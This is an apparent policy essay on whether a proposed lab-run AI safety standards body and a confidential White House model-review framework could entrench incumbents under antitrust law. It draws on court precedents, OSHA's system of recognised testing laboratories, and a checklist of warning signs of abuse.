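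His other example is an exemption from European competition law that carmakers won in 1985. They had argued that cars were so complex and important to safety that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them. The European Commission narrowed the exemption in 2002, partly to give independent garages access to the technical information they needed. An AI lab could use the same argument to keep outside firms from modifying or even examining its models.

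Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, so he gains if customers distrust them. But he does not oppose all rules. Two days later, he told a conference that the solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

The word "cartel" fits an agreement to slow down better than it fits a testing body. A cartel makes money by restricting what its members sell, and a tester that only publishes results doesn't restrict anything. Under Hassabis's plan, however, the same body could both test models and coordinate a slowdown.

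李 reports fears that SAFA will become an entry barrier and that open-source developers in particular will struggle to take part in setting its standards. If those standards later applied to them, they would have to follow rules their competitors wrote, perhaps with closed models in mind. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* quotes Nick Frosst, another Cohere founder, as arguing that AI becomes "another piece of tech oligarchy control" unless its users control it.

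The founders are not all hostile to open models. According to BetaKit, OpenAI and Google signed the summer's open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic was the main exception among the big companies, though Amodei agreed with its claim that such models widen access and strengthen competition.

### What the labs reply

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the joint work as a way to ensure the industry has enough time to develop AI safely, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed to airlines, which have long helped one another with safety. That comparison works for sharing accident reports but is less helpful for a test before release, because airlines do not decide whether a competitor's aircraft may fly.

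Hassabis had already tried to answer Gomez's charge in his July plan, which gives open-source representatives seats on the board and exempts start-ups and academic systems. Any developer whose model qualified could have "Frontier Lab" status. Hassabis expects labs to want this status, which he called a "prestige kind of asset" in remarks quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

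These offers help, but each has a limit. An open-source representative can object to a criterion and still lose the vote. Any developer that meets the benchmarks could hold the status, but the body itself would choose those benchmarks. If "Frontier Lab" status became prestigious, banks and governments would start to ask for it, which would bring the scheme closer to making a pass compulsory. Hassabis also made these offers for a federally supervised body, and by early December SAFA's founders had published no charter showing which of his promises they would keep.

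### The letter about the secret framework

The same worry arose over the government's own test. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework that his administration had finished in August (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but want the standards, requirements and structure published. They argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and may entrench the leading companies.

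There is good evidence that companies had unequal access to the White House AI framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the administration finished it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The AI Now Institute says Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would also know the details. A White House official told Axios that talks involved "many more" companies than the three labs. But Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left out smaller and open-source companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) concludes that the secrecy favours established companies.

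The evidence of harm is weaker. The letter names no developer that lost business because of the secrecy, and no law requires models to pass the review. The more immediate danger is that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about, a concern Semafor found in the industry. Their models would then reach the public without a government test, and the firms would also lose sales if buyers came to expect a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, already calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

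Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes the best case for keeping some of the review secret. It argues that the review's main value is to give the government a head start on new abilities in attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. That justifies hiding the hacking tasks, but not the confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms that Axios says the framework should contain. A small company needs to know those terms in advance because meeting them may take months.

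Pressure to publish has had a little success. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records, and the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Separately, a group of senators asked the administration for the public process and standards behind its limits on access to advanced models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*).

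### Whether the labs need an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss Amodei's request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in Washington Monthly.

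The officials who enforce antitrust law do not think safety work needs an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said the department was following the matter very closely and would meet any lab with a concern, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was considering updating 2014 guidance that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks.

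The department's interest predates the dispute. Woodward's predecessor, Omeed Assefi, said in April that his staff monitored information sharing between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Godoy reported that Gail Slater, an earlier head of the division, said it was legitimate to inquire into behaviour that cuts AI companies off from key inputs or distribution channels. If cloud companies demanded a certificate, AI companies without one would be cut off in this way.

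Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains when cooperation between labs risks breaking antitrust law. Existing law probably lets labs warn one another about a jailbreak or an attack, and joint testing can also be lawful. Talks about release dates, model capabilities, investment or the pace of development are riskier, because the labs compete on all of these. Even technical standards can break the law if they shape what a rival may sell.

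Friendly officials would not fully protect the labs, because private parties can sue too. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The suit is about the slowdown rather than the standards body, and publicly supporting one man's essay may not amount to an agreement.

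If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, though, the labs could not defend it simply by arguing that competition is dangerous. Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding this way in 1978, arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that only Congress could make that exception.

### Four cases about private gatekeepers

The Supreme Court has decided several cases about bodies that set standards for their members' rivals. The law in these cases would apply directly to an AI tester, but predicting how a court would treat the facts requires analogy.

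In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), Radiant made a gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival burner makers, ran a laboratory that awarded a seal of approval, and it twice refused to approve Radiant's burner. Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective, that its rivals influenced them, and that the utilities would not supply gas to a burner without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the suit. The Supreme Court revived it without deciding whether Radiant's account was true, holding that an agreement to withhold gas would be illegal even if it hurt only one small company.

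In AI, the equivalent of the gas is computing. A cloud company may decide on its own to host only certified models. If SAFA and several cloud companies agreed to refuse all other models, their agreement would resemble the one Radiant alleged, especially if the tests were not objective. Courts have since become less likely to condemn such agreements automatically, and they consider whether the group controls something that competitors need. Large-scale computing would probably count.

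*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how easily a company can misuse a standard. The society's safety code for boilers had become law in most states. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. It included a short time delay, which the market leader McDonnell & Miller's product did not. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. He and the chairman helped draft a question to the society about time delays. The chairman then drafted the society's reply, a letter implying that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers.

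The society argued that it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. The Court held it liable anyway, because the volunteers had appeared to act in its name. The Court reasoned that a standards body with that much influence is in the best position to prevent abuse, and will do so only if it has to pay when abuse occurs.

An AI body would face the same liability for employees whom the labs lend to it. No one who works for a lab or owns shares in it should interpret a criterion that is about to be applied to a rival's model. The body's own staff should answer questions about the criteria in writing and publish the answers for every developer to see.

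The abuse in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) was a packed vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt as law and many insurers and inspectors follow. Indian Head wanted the 1981 edition to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires, and an expert panel agreed. Makers of steel tubing then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied, the largest of them, recruited 155 of these people and paid their expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board upheld the result because nobody had broken its rules.

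Allied argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. The Court disagreed, because Allied had used its votes in a private body made up partly of competitors. A jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before tripling, for sales lost because the code left out its product. The labs may therefore lobby Congress for a testing law that hurts their rivals, but they take a legal risk if they arrange the same result inside SAFA. Any limit on votes per company should also count companies with large investment ties as one voter, because Alphabet, Google's parent, is a large investor in Anthropic.

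*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state board on which six of the eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competition, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering other businesses to stop whitening teeth, and many did. State agencies are usually immune from antitrust law, but the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be a competitor, must be able to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance rather than merely have the power to do so.

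If California gave a board of lab executives the power to block models, a state official would have to review each important decision. The case does not directly govern a federal scheme, because Congress can limit its own antitrust laws. Courts have found that close SEC supervision displaces antitrust law for some stock exchange rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an AI body that would report to the SEC, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. SAFA's founders would give up this possible protection from antitrust law if they went ahead without a supervisor.

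Under a 2004 law, a private standards body that loses an antitrust suit pays only the actual damages, instead of three times as much, if it has notified the Justice Department and the FTC and is open and balanced, with fair procedures and appeals. The law does not protect the companies that take part. SAFA would probably have to admit more than three labs to qualify. Its founders could also send a draft charter to the Justice Department, which can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

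### Several recognised laboratories

American law already makes some testing compulsory without giving one laboratory a monopoly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires independent approval for many kinds of workplace equipment, including most electrical equipment. Its rules once named two laboratories, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. A smaller competitor, MET Laboratories, challenged this in court, and in 1988 OSHA began to accept any laboratory that met published requirements. It now recognises about 20.

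A laboratory applies to OSHA for recognition to test products against particular written standards. It must have suitable equipment and staff, be independent of the companies that make, sell or use the products, and handle disputes fairly. OSHA audits the laboratory after recognising it. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. OSHA accepts a mark from any laboratory it has recognised for the relevant standard, so a manufacturer can switch if its laboratory is slow, expensive or biased.

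A tester can also lose a customer by being strict. In New York, thousands of licensed garages test cars' exhaust emissions. In a 2013 study of about 28 million of these tests, Victor Bennett and three colleagues found that garages passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, which suggests that some were cheating to keep customers. The garages all applied the same official test, so a common standard did not prevent leniency.

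AI testers would have more room to be lenient than garages do, except when testing for hacking, where tests are easiest to score. A government could therefore start by recognising several testers for hacking and keep a single public tester for the other dangers until testing methods improve, much as ARI's phased plan would.

UL's non-profit side writes many of the standards that its commercial side and rival testers use. If SAFA wrote the criteria, ran tests and certified other testers, it would have even more ways to disadvantage a competitor. It should at least give up certifying other testers, which a government agency could do instead.

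Developers also need a way to get a second opinion without being able to try testers until one passes their model. Suppose each tester wrongly fails 5% of safe models and wrongly passes 20% of dangerous ones, and testers' mistakes are independent. If a developer that fails can go to one other tester and needs only that tester's pass, 0.25% of safe models stay blocked, but 36% of dangerous ones get through. If the developer instead needs passes from two other testers, about 0.5% of safe models stay blocked and 23% of dangerous ones get through. Compared with allowing no appeal, this stricter rule overturns about nine in ten wrongful failures, with a fairly small rise in the share of dangerous models that pass, from 20% to 23%.

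It would also be cheap. If one model in ten failed and every developer appealed, the scheme would need at most one extra test for every five models. The developer should not choose the two extra testers, and the body should publish how many attempts each model needed.

### A checklist of warning signs

An outsider can look for these signs without seeing the test questions:

- The tester refuses small developers' models more often than large developers' models with similar results, or treats open-weight models more harshly than closed ones of the same ability.
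- Small developers wait longer, even after allowing for delays they caused themselves.
- Criteria change shortly before a rival's release. It is especially suspicious if the founders' own models would fail the new criteria but stay on sale.
- A criterion prescribes a method, such as selling only through the developer's own servers, when it could prescribe a result.
- New members join just before an important vote, or one company pays for other people to attend.
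- A lab's employee interprets a criterion for a rival's model, or the tester's letters turn up in a lab's sales material.
- Labs repeatedly change prices or launch dates while a rival's model is in a confidential test.
- Developers often fail but nobody appeals, or nobody who appeals ever wins.
- The body certifies only testers that its founders already use, and gives the others no reasons.
- Cloud companies, insurers or government departments start to require one named certificate instead of accepting any recognised tester's.

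Any of these can have an innocent cause. A tester may tighten its criteria just before a rival's release because it has discovered a new danger, and it should be free to do so. To make abuse harder, the tester should use the criteria in force when the developer applied, unless an official with no ties to the labs approves an emergency change and publishes the reason. The change should also apply to models already on sale.

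The counts will also be small. If a tester refuses 2 of 20 models from large developers and 2 of 4 from small ones, the refusal rate is five times as high for small developers. But a gap at least that large would appear about 11% of the time if the four refusals were random. A reviewer who sees such figures should check, for each refused model, whether a large developer's model with a similar score passed.
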